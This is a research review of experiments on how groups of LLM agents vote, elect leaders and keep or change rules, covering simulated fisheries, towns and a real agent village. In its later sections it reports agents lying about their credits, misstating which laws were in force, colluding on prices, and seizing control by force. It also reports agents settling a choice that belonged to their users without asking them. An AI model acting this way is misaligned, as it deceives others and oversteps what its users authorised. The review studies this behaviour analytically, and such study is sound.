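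Procedure also matters. One note permitted removal only after a documented violation and a prior warning. The ballot mentioned neither, and approval fell by 15 points. A no vote here may just mean the agent was following the rules.

The form of the ballot can matter even when nobody faces removal. The harmless version of the replayed law, with immediate effect, won 80% of ballots when they summarised it in a sentence and 40% when they showed its code. The labels on options can also change models' moral judgements, as Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* when they replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". Live voters in the fishery saw summaries, so unreadable code is unlikely to explain why they rejected so many catch limits.

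### Does voting no mean preferring the old rules?

On all of Rehm's ballots, "yes" means changing the rules and "no" means keeping them. An agent that dislikes a particular law, prefers not to act, favours the present arrangement or tends to answer "no" will cast the same "no" vote.

Studies in other settings have found evidence for each of the last three tendencies. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models endorsed inaction in moral dilemmas more often than people did. All the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", even when rephrasing the question changed what "no" meant. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) tested LLM agents for status-quo bias, using a version of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's test about how to divide a safety budget. All the models showed considerable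 bias, though GPT-4o showed less.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates a preference for inaction from a preference for an outcome. In one of its scenarios, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. The friend waits for the agent's instruction in one version and goes ahead unless the agent objects in the other. An agent that cares about the outcome should act in only one of the two versions. An agent that declines to act in both is choosing inaction regardless of what happens to the deer.

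Across 218 such pairs, eight models chose inaction both times in 6% to 55% of cases. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary decisions, because the researchers picked dilemmas on which different moral theories disagree. The average was 30% for these dilemmas and 17% for a random sample from the wider pool. The results could also reflect either a preference for inaction or a habit of answering "no", because "no" meant inaction in both versions.

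The same reversal would work in the fishery. Half of the groups could vote on whether to adopt a catch limit, and the other half could start with that limit and vote on whether to abolish it. Each ballot could list, in random order, the options "keep the present rule" and "change it", to rule out a habit of saying "no".

A general tendency to vote no cannot explain all the results, because the harmless versions of the replayed law won a majority of ballots and agents in one simulated town approved nearly everything.

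The live fishery is also weak evidence of institutional inertia because its groups started without laws and often passed some. In the ample fishery, they passed 226 of 852 proposals (27%), or between five and six laws per run, which was enough to give most groups a chance to replace the arrangement they began with.

It is harder to tell whether the agents kept the laws they passed, because laws stay in force by default and Rehm reports no count of repeals. The earlier version had no command for deleting a law, though agents could propose another with a different catch limit. The software could also strike out an enacted law that had become invalid. A law that survived to round 12 may therefore have had the group's continued support, or the agents may never have reconsidered it. The record of proposals and votes could help distinguish these cases if it showed how often agents tried to change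 an existing law and how often they succeeded.

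## Do LLM groups accept leaders, and do they ever remove them?

Groups of LLM agents readily accept leaders, and they hardly ever replace their current leader when several candidates compete and each agent has one vote. Choosing a leader is a way of choosing an institution, because the group decides who will make later decisions. The researcher installed the single decider in Rehm's fishery, but most of the leaders below got their position from the other agents.

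### Submitting to a robber

A group can end up with a ruler without holding an election. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) put nine GPT-3.5 agents into a survival game to see whether they would give up their freedom to a ruler in return for safety, as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes expected people to do. Each agent started with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Every day it could farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away, though none ever gave anything away.

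An agent that is being robbed can resist or concede. If it resists, the two fight, and its chance of winning is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(own strength − robber's strength)))

so an agent that is one point stronger wins about 73% of the time. If it concedes, it becomes the robber's subordinate for good. It can't refuse when its superior robs it again, but the superior is expected to protect it from everyone else. Dai and colleagues counted a group as having a ruler once all the agents had conceded to the same one.

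This happened in all four baseline runs, on day 21 in the run described in detail. Robberies made up more than 60% of actions at first. They became rarer as agents submitted, while farming and trade increased.

The design pushed the agents in this direction. They could submit to a ruler but could not withdraw, so a ruler needed no continuing support. Dai and colleagues also told each robbed agent to weigh its desire for peace against its desire for glory and its chance of winning, and to concede only after losing many times to the same robber. The prompt described the agents as self-centred and told them that winning fights would raise their social position. Hunger did not cause all the robbery, since 10 units of land yield an average of 5 units of food a day.

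The results changed with the settings in ways that fit these instructions. Agents normally remembered their last 30 actions. When they remembered only one day, a ruler took more than 90 days to emerge on average, and sometimes none did, presumably because agents that forget their defeats can't count them. When the researchers restricted the model to its most likely answers, agents only robbed and resisted. Groups of 5 or 15 behaved much like groups of 9. Each variation had only three runs.

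Agents that have not been robbed also accept leaders. In *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (2024), agents electing a leader often voted for another agent instead of themselves. Teams of three GPT-4 agents worked more efficiently with an elected leader than with a fixed one, though the published difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test.

### Elected leaders in the fishery

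*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to the fishery from *Cooperate or Collapse*. The lake again holds up to 100 tons of fish, but the software now multiplies the remaining stock by a random number between 1 and 3. The game ends after six cycles, or sooner if fewer than about 5 tons are left. When the lake is full and regrowth is average, each of the eight agents can safely take 6.25 tons.

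Four of the eight agents are permanent candidates, and only the other four vote. Each candidate has a private motive. An altruistic candidate puts the group's catch first, even when that leaves it worse off, while a prosocial one wants everyone to do well, including itself. An individualistic candidate cares only about its own catch, and a competitive one wants to catch more than the others. Some groups have one candidate of each kind, and others have a mix that leans towards altruism or competition.

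At the start of each cycle, every candidate writes an agenda covering its principles, the fishing quotas and how it would enforce them. The voters see the agendas in random order and cast one vote each. The candidate with the most votes wins, and the software breaks ties at random. All agents then see the winning agenda and fish in private. The leader reports on the catches, using figures that only it can see, and opens a discussion. The leader cannot enforce its quotas.

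Voters mostly chose well. In groups with one candidate of each kind, the altruistic and prosocial candidates together received three to four votes per cycle, and the competitive one often got none. But the choice was sometimes easy. One individualistic candidate announced that it would divide the other fishers so that they could not unite against it. Another could have hidden its reasoning but wrote that it would look for ways to bend the rules without getting caught.

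Faulkner and colleagues report that groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish in total than leaderless groups and survived 128.6% longer. The gains in their tables are smaller, at about 43% in catch and 58% in survival time. These figures are averaged across eight combinations of model, group size and instructions about honesty, each with the same number of runs.

These are the results for groups of eight whose agents were told to be honest. Each cell gives the total catch in tons, followed by the number of cycles the group survived:

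| Model | No leader | Fixed competitive leader | Fixed prosocial leader | Elected leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 118 (1.9) | 101 (1.1) | 221 (5.8) | 179 (4.5) |
| GPT-4.1 | 153 (3.5) | 100 (1.0) | 173 (6.0) | 178 (5.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 114 (5.9) | 100 (1.0) | 224 (6.0) | 213 (5.7) |

A catch of 100 tons in one cycle means the group emptied the lake immediately. Leaderless Gemini groups, by contrast, nearly always survived but caught little, so elected leaders raised their catch without helping them last longer.

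Elections also beat fixed leaders overall, by 16.7% in catch and 35.5% in survival time. Much of this advantage comes from avoiding competitive leaders. Excluding those leaders, the other fixed leaders in these honest groups averaged 189 tons with GPT-4o and 220 with Gemini, more than the elected leaders did. With GPT-4.1 they averaged 168 tons, which was less than the elected leaders. A group that knows it has a good leader may gain nothing from elections, but one that doesn't know its leader's motives gains some protection from a bad leader.

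The protection is weaker when agents may deceive each other. Groups of eight GPT-4.1 agents that were allowed to deceive survived 3.3 cycles with elections and 3.4 without any leader. It is also unclear how much of the gain over leaderless groups comes from voting, because the leaderless groups also lacked agendas and reports. A written quota might have helped them even without a vote.

All four candidates stood again in every cycle, so sitting leaders could lose. Faulkner and colleagues published the votes for each type of candidate, but not how often leaders were re-elected. With GPT-4.1, altruistic candidates gained support in the later cycles, so voters did not always repeat their first choice.

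### Managers who keep winning

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* counted how often leaders lost. It tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3, in a public goods game with five agents and 20 rounds. Each agent gets 20 tokens a round, and contributions are multiplied by 1.6. One of the five agents is the manager, who also has 10 tokens a round for punishments and 10 for rewards. Each punishment token takes three tokens from another agent, and each reward token gives another agent three.

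The group votes every five rounds. The manager first defends its record, then all candidates give speeches and may send private offers to individual voters. Each agent has one vote, which the manager may cast for itself. The election uses plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most votes wins, so a manager can win with far less than half of the votes, unlike a law that needs 70% approval. The software breaks ties at random.

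In groups where all five agents used the same model, the first elected manager won all 27 later elections. In mixed groups, 4 of 48 elections changed the manager, and each time the job passed between Grok and Claude agents.

The researchers conclude that groups need a mix of models to replace their leaders, but the evidence is weak. If a change of manager were equally likely in all 75 elections, all four changes would fall in the mixed groups about 16% of the time. A 20-round game can also have at most four elections, so the 27 elections in unmixed groups may come from as few as seven groups.

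### How two votes out of five can be enough

The researchers attribute the managers' success to vote splitting. Agents spread their votes over several candidates, so the manager could win even when many voted for someone else.

Suppose five agents, A, B, C, D and E, are voting for a manager, and A currently holds the job. A and B vote for A, while C, D and E each vote for themselves. A wins with two votes, even though three of the five agents voted for someone else. If those three had all voted for C, A would have lost by three votes to two.

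A can win even if none of these voters favours it for being in office. If C had been the manager and everyone had voted the same way, A would still have won and C would have lost its job. Plurality voting elects whoever has the largest group of supporters, so the manager stays the same as long as that group does.

The votes do have to stay the same, however. If all five agents voted at random, the manager would keep its job in only one election out of five. A slightly more realistic model shows how hard it is to win 27 times in a row. Suppose the manager votes for itself, and each of the other four votes for the manager with probability *p* and for itself otherwise. The manager can lose only if nobody else votes for it, which leaves a five-way tie that it loses four times out of five. Its chance of staying is therefore

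P(stay) = 1 − 0.8 × (1 − *p*)⁴

With *p* = 0.4, the manager wins 90% of elections but has only about a 5% chance of winning 27 in a row. For the manager to have an even chance of winning all 27, *p* has to be about 0.58. The manager would then average 3.3 votes, which is a majority, and divisions among its opponents would rarely matter.

So vote splitting can explain the unbroken record only if agents voted much the same way each time. That is plausible for copies of one model that have seen nearly the same history. The steady support could come from the manager's performance, a preference for whoever is in office, or even a habit that looks like loyalty but is only picking a particular agent number.

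### What voters knew about their managers

Voters saw the group's total contributions, but only the manager saw what each agent had contributed. In the standard version of the game, voters also saw whom the manager had punished or rewarded, by how much, and how the manager justified it. They could therefore tell whether the group was doing well, but not whether a punished agent had contributed less than the others.

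They knew even less about the alternatives. In the same-model groups, only the first winner managed anything after that election, so voters could judge the other four candidates only by their speeches. The group never learned how those candidates would have managed, just as voters in Fernandez and Rodrik's model never learn how a rejected reform would have turned out.

Private deals are less likely to explain the managers' success. Only Claude and Qwen agents offered deals when the manager had no salary, but agents from every model except GPT-4o did when the manager earned 5 extra tokens a round. Agents kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace from the vote to the reward, so an offer did little to secure a vote.

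### Were the managers worth keeping?

The same-model groups probably lost little by keeping their managers. The researchers also ran groups with a permanent manager and groups where the job passed to the next agent every round. These are the average earnings per agent, in tokens above the starting balance:

| Model | Permanent manager | Elected manager | Rotating manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 340 | 334 | 340 |
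| Grok 3 | 330 | 310 | 309 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 323 | 328 | 326 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 310 | 296 | 305 |
| GPT-4o | 279 | 270 | 305 |
| Qwen Plus | 227 | 230 | 209 |

Elections brought no clear benefit. Averaged over the six models, agents earned 302 tokens with a permanent manager, 295 with an elected one and 299 with a rotating one. The researchers give no margins of error, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o groups, however, earned 35 more tokens per agent when the job rotated than when they elected a manager.

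This makes sense when every candidate is a copy of the same model. A challenger would probably have managed much as the incumbent did, so voters had little to gain by replacing it.

The choice of manager matters more in mixed groups. When four workers of one model had a permanent manager of another, Claude workers contributed about 20 tokens each under Grok but only 10 under Qwen. Qwen workers contributed 18 or 19 tokens under Claude or Grok and 13 under GPT-4o. Each pairing had only two runs, but the results suggest that a mixed group could contribute much less if it is stuck with the wrong manager. Mixed groups with elected managers still did well, with average contributions of about 15 to 20 tokens. Claude and Grok, the two models that replaced each other as manager, were also among the top three in the same-model groups under all three arrangements.

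### Voting rules that opponents cannot split

The researchers used only plurality voting, so they could not test how much of the managers' success depended on it. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes several other voting rules as part of a planned test of whether LLM voters can manipulate elections. Two of these rules would change the result in the five-voter example if C, D and E all like A least.

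Under approval voting, each agent can vote for as many candidates as it likes. If C, D and E approve of one another, they get three votes each and A gets two. Under instant-runoff voting, agents rank the candidates. The software repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and passes its votes to the next choice on each ballot. It removes B first, because B has no first-place votes, and then two of C, D and E, one at a time. The remaining one then has three votes and beats A.

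But if D's second choice is A, A can win the runoff with three votes and stay because a majority prefers it to the last remaining challenger. Rerunning the manager elections with ranked ballots would show which managers had won only because their opponents were divided. The researchers could also count the same ballots under both rules, although agents may vote differently when they know the rule.

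Opponents can also unite under plurality voting if they see that they are splitting the vote. In a leader election in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), one agent asked a rival candidate to "stop splintering the vote and rally behind Agent 2". That election was in its ninth round, and agents could see how others were voting. The manager elections had a single ballot each, which gave opponents less chance to coordinate. A second ballot might help. In *PoliticalSim*, Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) let LLM voters vote again after seeing the first totals, but they also told voters about wasted votes and named the likely winners. Researchers would have to show agents the totals without this advice to find out whether they can unite unaided.

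*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) had workers choose at the end of each simulated tax year between the agent that set their taxes and one challenger, so opponents could not split their votes. Leadership changed almost every year in a run with 100 workers. The contrast fits the explanation that split votes keep leaders in office, but this experiment also used a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, and gave workers different interests and a concrete tax plan to vote on.

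Frequent changes of leader did not always make leaders answerable to everyone. In a run with three agents, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

### The voters' part and the rule's part

The same agent won 27 manager elections in a row because enough voters consistently supported it. Plurality voting cannot produce such a streak from votes that change at random, but it does explain why so little support was enough. Two steady votes out of five can keep a manager in office when the other three voters disagree about a replacement.

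Whether the rule or the voters' steady support mattered more depends on how many votes the managers usually received, and the researchers did not publish the counts. Managers with three or more votes would also have won under a simple majority rule, so they stayed in office because the voters supported them. Managers with two votes stayed because of the rule whenever the other three agents would all have preferred the same challenger. A researcher could test whether the steady votes included a bias towards the incumbent by putting a randomly chosen agent in office before the first election and checking whether it gets more votes than it does as a challenger.

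## What happens to institutions over days and weeks?

Over 15 days in simulated towns, the groups of agents that stayed alive and active added many laws to their original ones. The researchers did not count repealed laws, and there is little sign that the new laws changed how agents behaved. The clearest exception is a vote that removed two offenders from their town. In other experiments, agents have set up arrangements that the experimenters had not offered them, including truces, contests to settle a dispute and agreements to keep prices high.

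### Five towns with the same starting laws

Akkil and colleagues put ten agents in each of five copies of their town. Four of the towns used a single model each: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four models. All five towns had the same roles, laws, tools and resources. Because the runs were long, the researchers used cheaper models rather than each company's best.

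Agents die if their energy runs out, and they need credits to recharge it. Each starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits away or steal them. The software permits theft, assault and arson, but the instructions describe them as crimes.

The founding constitution has five articles. The first lets agents amend the constitution if 70% of all agents vote in favour, counting the proposer as a yes. The second requires every agent to take part in votes and use independent judgement. The third ties an agent's standing to what it contributes and requires evidence for claims of progress. The fourth lets agents change their identity but not escape responsibility for past actions. Under the fifth, agents earn credits by contributing to the city. When a proposal passes, a separate LLM agent, the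 town hall administrator, carries it out by amending the constitution, registering a new tool, or creating or removing an agent.

These are the results of one run per town:

| Town | Share of votes in favour | Articles added | Crimes | Agents left (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 32 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 12 | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 63% | 15 | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 80% | 0 | 183 | 0 |
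| GPT-5-mini | no votes | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals. The Gemini town had 26 proposals and the Grok town only a few. The GPT-5-mini agents made two proposals and never voted on either, although the constitution made voting compulsory. They also neglected their energy, and all of them died within seven days. The Grok agents lasted about four days.

The crime figures come from the blog post in which Akkil and colleagues first described the towns. Their paper reports 237 violations in the mixed town, not the blog post's 352, and it attributes 28 arsons to an agent called Flora in one passage and 56 in another. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but the ranking of the towns is the same either way.

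A proposal can get mostly yes votes and still fail, because an agent that doesn't vote counts against it just as a no vote does. If four agents vote for a proposal and one votes against, 80% of the votes are in favour. But even counting the proposer, only five of the ten agents support it, and it needs seven. So the Grok agents may have added nothing to the constitution, even though 80% of their votes were in favour.

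### New laws on top of old ones

The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactive agents, a rule that public research claims must be testable, a system of reputation scores and a market for credits. By the end they had added 32 articles to the original five.

The agents did make law, but many of the ideas in it were already in the material the researchers had given them. Flora, which proposed the tax on inactivity, had been assigned a role that involved pushing for taxes and penalties and making it expensive to do nothing. The rule on testable claims extends the third founding article, which already required evidence. Another agent's role was to bet publicly on its predictions, which may explain a later article on wagers.

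We can't tell whether any founding article was repealed, because the researchers' measure of constitutional growth counts only new articles. A town that added 32 and repealed none would get the same score as one that added 32 and repealed all five originals. None of the laws they describe changes the 70% threshold. To measure institutional inertia, someone would have to follow each founding article to the last day and record whether agents had tried to change it. The logs of proposals and votes should make this possible.

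The 70% threshold became stricter as agents died, although no one amended it. Ten agents need seven votes to reach 70%. Five need four votes, or 80%, and three need all three, because two out of three is only 67%. Any one of the mixed town's three survivors could therefore block any change, which no single agent could do at the start.

### Does 98% approval mean a healthy democracy?

Angelo (2026) called the Claude town a "largely stable democratic society with zero crime" in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*. Akkil and colleagues were less sure, and in their blog post they described the voting as a rubber stamp, with high participation but hardly any meaningful dissent. Their paper repeats the label but adds that so much voting suggests the agents were actively engaged.

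The published figures imply that the Claude agents voted down at most two of their 58 proposals in 15 days. They cast 332 votes, 98% of them in favour, so between five and eight were against. A proposal needs the support of seven of the ten agents, so it is certain to fail only if at least four oppose it.

They also left 190 of 522 possible votes uncast. Nine agents besides the proposer could vote on each proposal. Some may have stayed away, but others probably had no chance to vote, because a proposal passed automatically at the sixth yes vote. If every missing vote had been a no, support would have been 62%. That is very unlikely, but the 98% is still better evidence about the agents who voted first than about the rest.

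The agents approved nearly every proposal, even though their prompt told them to weigh the pros and cons of each and not simply vote for everything. One agent, the conflict mediator, was also assigned to challenge easy agreement. Acquiescence, a tendency to vote yes whatever the proposal says, is therefore a serious possibility.

A more favourable explanation is that the agents may have settled their disagreements before the vote, since they could comment on a proposal and its author could revise it. The administrator also checked proposals for duplication, so similar drafts did not have to compete as they did in Rehm's fishery. A group that drafts only sensible laws should approve most of them. Akkil and colleagues treat a 55% to 85% share of yes votes as healthy, but a group could fall in that range by approving bad laws and rejecting good ones.

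A better test would be to plant proposals that a careful voter should reject, such as one that gives all credits to a single agent, or a pair that contradict each other. If the Claude agents approved those too, their approval would not be evidence of the quality of their laws.

The Claude town had no crime, but its agents did deceive each other. Akkil and colleagues had an LLM search the agents' actions for deception, then checked its findings against the records of credits and votes. They confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town, the most of any town. In nearly all of them, an agent that still had credits told others that it had run out and would shut down. Repeated messages inflate the count, since telling five agents the same lie counts as five cases.

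### Did the laws change what agents did?

The Claude agents committed no crimes even before their laws existed, so their crime rate is no evidence of whether the laws worked. In the Gemini town, crime was still rising at the end of the run, after the agents had added as many as 12 articles. It might have risen faster without those articles, but there was no town without lawmaking for comparison.

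Deception gives a slightly better test. The Claude agents adopted the rule on testable claims on the first day, but all the deception the search flagged in their town came from the tenth day on. The rule covered research claims rather than pleas for credits, so this wasn't quite a breach of it, but the agents' instructions already prohibited deception.

In one case the laws may even have encouraged falsehoods. Besides the 18 confirmed cases, the search flagged 11 actions from two experiments in which agents spread claims they knew to be false to see how the others would react. Akkil and colleagues say the town's articles on falsifiability rewarded this kind of work. If so, the agents did respond to their laws, but not in the way a rule about honest evidence was meant to influence them.

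A law may achieve nothing even if it passes and has an administrator to carry it out. In the mixed town, the agents approved a proposal to create a new member called Lux. The administrator marked it as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for its arrival and published a welcome letter. Agents also made false statements about which laws were in force. Flora announced that an article was active although the others had rejected it, and 37 hours after a proposal failed, another agent said it had passed.

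Votes had more effect when they removed someone. Flora and its partner Mira, both Gemini agents, committed 216 of the 237 violations that the paper counts in the mixed town. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a feature on a Chinese technology site, reports that the other agents proposed expelling both at once. Flora voted against the proposal, but Mira voted for it, and it passed four to one. In its diary, Mira called its vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

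The proposal needed 70% of the vote, or four of the five voters, so Flora and Mira could have blocked it together. A threshold this high can protect a minority from the majority, but in a small group it can also protect two offenders from everyone else. The vote contrasts with Rehm's fishery, where groups almost never removed a named member. Flora and Mira had burned down buildings for days, which gave the others a stronger reason to act than scarcity gave the fishery groups.

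The expulsion may help explain why crime in the mixed town levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but the deaths of other agents and the removal of the two worst offenders could have had the same effect. Comparing the crime count before and after each death or removal would help separate these explanations.

The other agents in a town may affect an agent's behavior more than the town's laws do. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town, which had the same founding laws. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the 4.6% covers all ten roles, including the conflict mediator, while Grok agents had only three of the roles in the mixed town. Claude agents broke the rules more often in the mixed town than in their own. One of them threatened Flora and stole from it twice, after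 Flora had burned down its home and burned the library twice. These were the only violations by Claude agents in 8,168 actions in the mixed town.

### What can one run per town show?

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that its general character stayed the same between runs, though the numbers varied. They published the numbers from one run of each town, which they considered representative.

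They don't report by how much, which matters for most comparisons between the towns. The 332 votes in the Claude town are not independent, because ten copies of one model cast them after living through the same events. If the share of yes votes typically moved by 15 points from one run to the next, the difference between 63% in the mixed town and 73% in the Gemini town could easily be chance. The 35-point gap between the Claude town and the mixed one would be harder to attribute to chance.

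One run is enough to show that a group of agents can approve nearly every proposal for two weeks, or that another group can vote out its worst offenders. Estimating how often either happens takes many runs. A first step would be to publish the results of the other runs, which would cost little because the researchers have already paid for them.

Agents in some towns also had less time to make laws. A Grok agent that died on day four, for example, could not amend laws in the second week. Comparing all five towns over their first three or four days would distinguish a lack of interest in lawmaking from a lack of time.

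### Practices that nobody voted on

Agents can also organise themselves without voting. In Project Sid, a 2024 experiment by the company Altera, 30 agents with no assigned jobs had to survive and build a village together in the video game *Minecraft*. Huxiu reports that within 20-minute runs they settled into 15 roles, including farmer, miner, guard and blacksmith. When the researchers removed the function that helped agents work out what others were trying to do, the roles became less distinct and agents kept switching tasks.

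The roles also changed with the researchers' goal for the village. Scouts and strategists appeared when the goal was to strengthen its defences, and curators and collectors when the goal was to develop art. So the agents chose who did what, but the researchers strongly influenced what work there was to do. Twenty minutes is too short to find out whether such a division of labour lasts once the goal changes or members leave.

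Some unplanned arrangements help the members at the expense of everyone else. In a pricing experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount. Each agent was supposed to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. When they had no way to talk, they watched the public listings and matched one another's prices to the penny.

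Such an agreement is fragile in theory. Suppose three sellers pay 10 for each item and agree to charge at least 15, and 30 customers buy from whoever is cheapest. Each seller gets ten customers and earns 50. A seller that drops its price to 14 gets all 30 customers and earns 120, until the others follow. The agreement survives only if sellers expect the others to follow, so seeing each other's prices can be enough to sustain it.

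Agents don't always find a rule when they need one. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents with no other way to coordinate shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million jobs. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but expects the forum's success to depend on the model and on what the agents are told to do.

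### Truces and contests

Anthropic also tested agents whose instructions conflicted. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted up to four hours. The agents usually assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and started to fight over the program.

The conflict could end with one agent winning by force, all but one giving up, or all three agreeing on a truce, or it could continue until time ran out. A truce meant every agent accepted the settlement, whether some stood down or they found another way to decide. In many of the successful cases, the agents apologised, undid the damage and asked a human to step in.

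Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of their 120 runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly reached some kind of settlement within two hours. The 98% figure is much more reliable than any from the five towns because each model had 120 separate runs. Allowing for the margin of error, the true rate for this set-up is between about 94% and 99.5%.

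In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 that ended in a truce, one agent had first taken control by force and only later gave it up. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative, and that they can use force faster.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest. They agreed to compare how well the program performed in each language and to let the winner keep it. This is a small institution, with a rule for making the decision and an understanding that the losers will accept it. The losers did accept the result, although nothing enforced it.

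The contest was less neutral than it looked, because each agent knew which language it needed to win when the agents chose the rules. The agent that had to use the language Rust expected Rust to win on performance, and it looked for criteria that would favour Rust while seeming fair to the others. They could instead have asked a human to pick the criteria, or drawn lots.

Each agent also had a user who wanted the program in a particular language, and the agents that lost gave up on that without asking their users. Standing down was probably better than fighting for four hours, but the choice of language belonged to the users, and the agents made it among themselves.

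### The Californian agents' charter

The next case took place among real people at Edge Esmeralda, a temporary village in Healdsburg, California, where several hundred people live and work together for up to a month. In June 2026, each resident could have a personal agent that read the village calendar, signed them up for events and looked for people they might want to meet. In all, 239 agents took part.

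In Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, the organisers report that a resident built a public forum for the agents, who wrote 469 posts there and worked on a "living constitution". Huxiu adds that the agents drafted it spontaneously and that it was about what rules they should follow and how they should work together.

"Spontaneously" may be too strong. Before the village opened, Edge Esmeralda (2026) had announced the project as a test of whether personal agents could help a community deliberate and govern itself. Residents knew this, and an agent's forum posts may follow its owner's suggestions. We can't tell how much of the charter was the agents' idea without seeing the instructions each owner gave.

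It's also unclear whether the agents ever adopted the Californian charter. Neither account mentions a vote, a penalty for breaking it or a case in which an agent changed its behaviour because of it, so on the published evidence it was a draft. The number of agents who wrote it is also unknown. The 469 posts average fewer than two per agent, but a few agents could have written most of them.

Two disputes on the forum show what such a charter would have to deal with. On 13 June, two agents appeared to join the same discussion, but the records showed that both posts came from one account, which might have been counted twice in a vote. On 18 June, an agent called PoolParty proposed to package the forum's discussions and earn money from them. Other agents objected that this would turn a community into a content business, and the argument went on for several rounds. Huxiu does not report how it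 ended.

The village also had a commons problem. The agents paid for language model use with credits, and Cosmos Institute reports that they exhausted the shared supply while serving their individual owners. This resembled the fishery games, except that the experimenters hadn't planned it. The organisers don't say in their account whether the agents discussed a limit.

### Rules that people wrote for their agents

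Other rules in the village had more obvious effects, but people rather than agents wrote them. About twenty residents, unprompted by the organisers, gave their agents explicit policies for negotiating introductions with other agents. Each policy binds only one agent, but it would matter to the whole group if others copied it. The organisers don't report whether they did.

The most consequential decisions followed a procedure called Simocracy. Residents created 82 AI representatives, each with its own values and a written constitution, to divide a community fund of $10,000 among 35 proposals. In each of ten rounds, the representatives that took part estimated how much additional value each proposal would bring at different levels of funding. A program then combined the estimates and allocated $1,000. The money went to 3D printer filament, a sauna and a study of trauma, among other things.

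The representatives decided where the money went but did not choose the procedure, so this was an operational choice in Ostrom's terms. Their owners never confirmed the final allocation. One owner said their representative had voted much as they would have, while another had to correct a vote. Cosmos Institute concludes that more serious decisions would need the owners' approval, along with rules on identity, voting weight, withdrawal and appeal.

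### What a real community can and cannot show

Real use reveals problems that nobody thought to put in an experiment, such as one account speaking as two agents. It also involves real money and owners who can complain. Anthropic based its experiment with conflicting instructions on behaviour it had seen in real use, so researchers can also use observation to decide what to test.

But this was only one village, so we don't know how many similar groups would draft a charter, or whether these agents would have behaved differently without one. The organisers and their partners also built much of the system they were reporting on. Their slides for new users, Edge Esmeralda's *Agent Village Experiment* (2026), told residents they could reset their agent or leave at any time. Agents that disliked the forum's rules, or whose owners did, may therefore have disappeared from the record.

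The village closed on 27 June, before anyone could see whether the charter would last once its authors' first enthusiasm faded. In the next village, Cosmos Institute wants to compare activities led by people, activities led by agents with human approval, and a mixture of the two. To learn whether a charter matters, the organisers would also need to divide the agents into several forums, give a charter to only some of the forums, and record which rules the agents still followed in the last week.

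## What makes LLM groups keep or change their rules?

Whether a group of LLM agents keeps its rules seems to depend more on what comes to a vote and how the votes are combined than on a general preference for old or new rules. In tests, single models do tend to choose pre-filled options and stick with their own earlier choices. It is unknown how far either tendency carries over to a group's institutions, because no LLM study found so far has randomly assigned groups to different starting institutions and then let the groups change them.

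### Swapping which option is current

Samuelson and Zeckhauser's test also works with two options, each labelled as the current one in turn. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, adapted their question about teaching jobs. Besides a neutral version with two new offers, they used one in which the person already works at College A and can stay or move, and another in which the person already works at College B. The size of the bias is

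effect = share choosing A when A is current − share choosing A when B is current

Pilli and Nallur first gave the test to people through a chatbot. Of those who already worked at College A, 70% chose College A, compared with 53% of those who worked at College B, an effect of 17 percentage points. On a question about dividing a road safety budget, the effect was 37 points.

Pilli and Nallur report no bias on a third question, about investments, but they appear to have compared the wrong figures. Their effect size matches a comparison between the 74% who kept a moderate-risk investment and the 78% who kept a high-risk one, which are close because most people in both groups kept what they had. Only 22% chose the moderate-risk investment when the high-risk one was current, so by the formula above the effect is 52 points, the largest of the three, unless the rows in the published table are mislabelled.

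Agents based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 then answered the same questions and closely reproduced the human biases. However, each agent had to predict what one particular participant would choose, given that person's background and chat transcript. Even an unbiased model would give biased answers if it predicted well. The result therefore shows that the models can predict human biases, but not whether they would show those biases when making their own choices.

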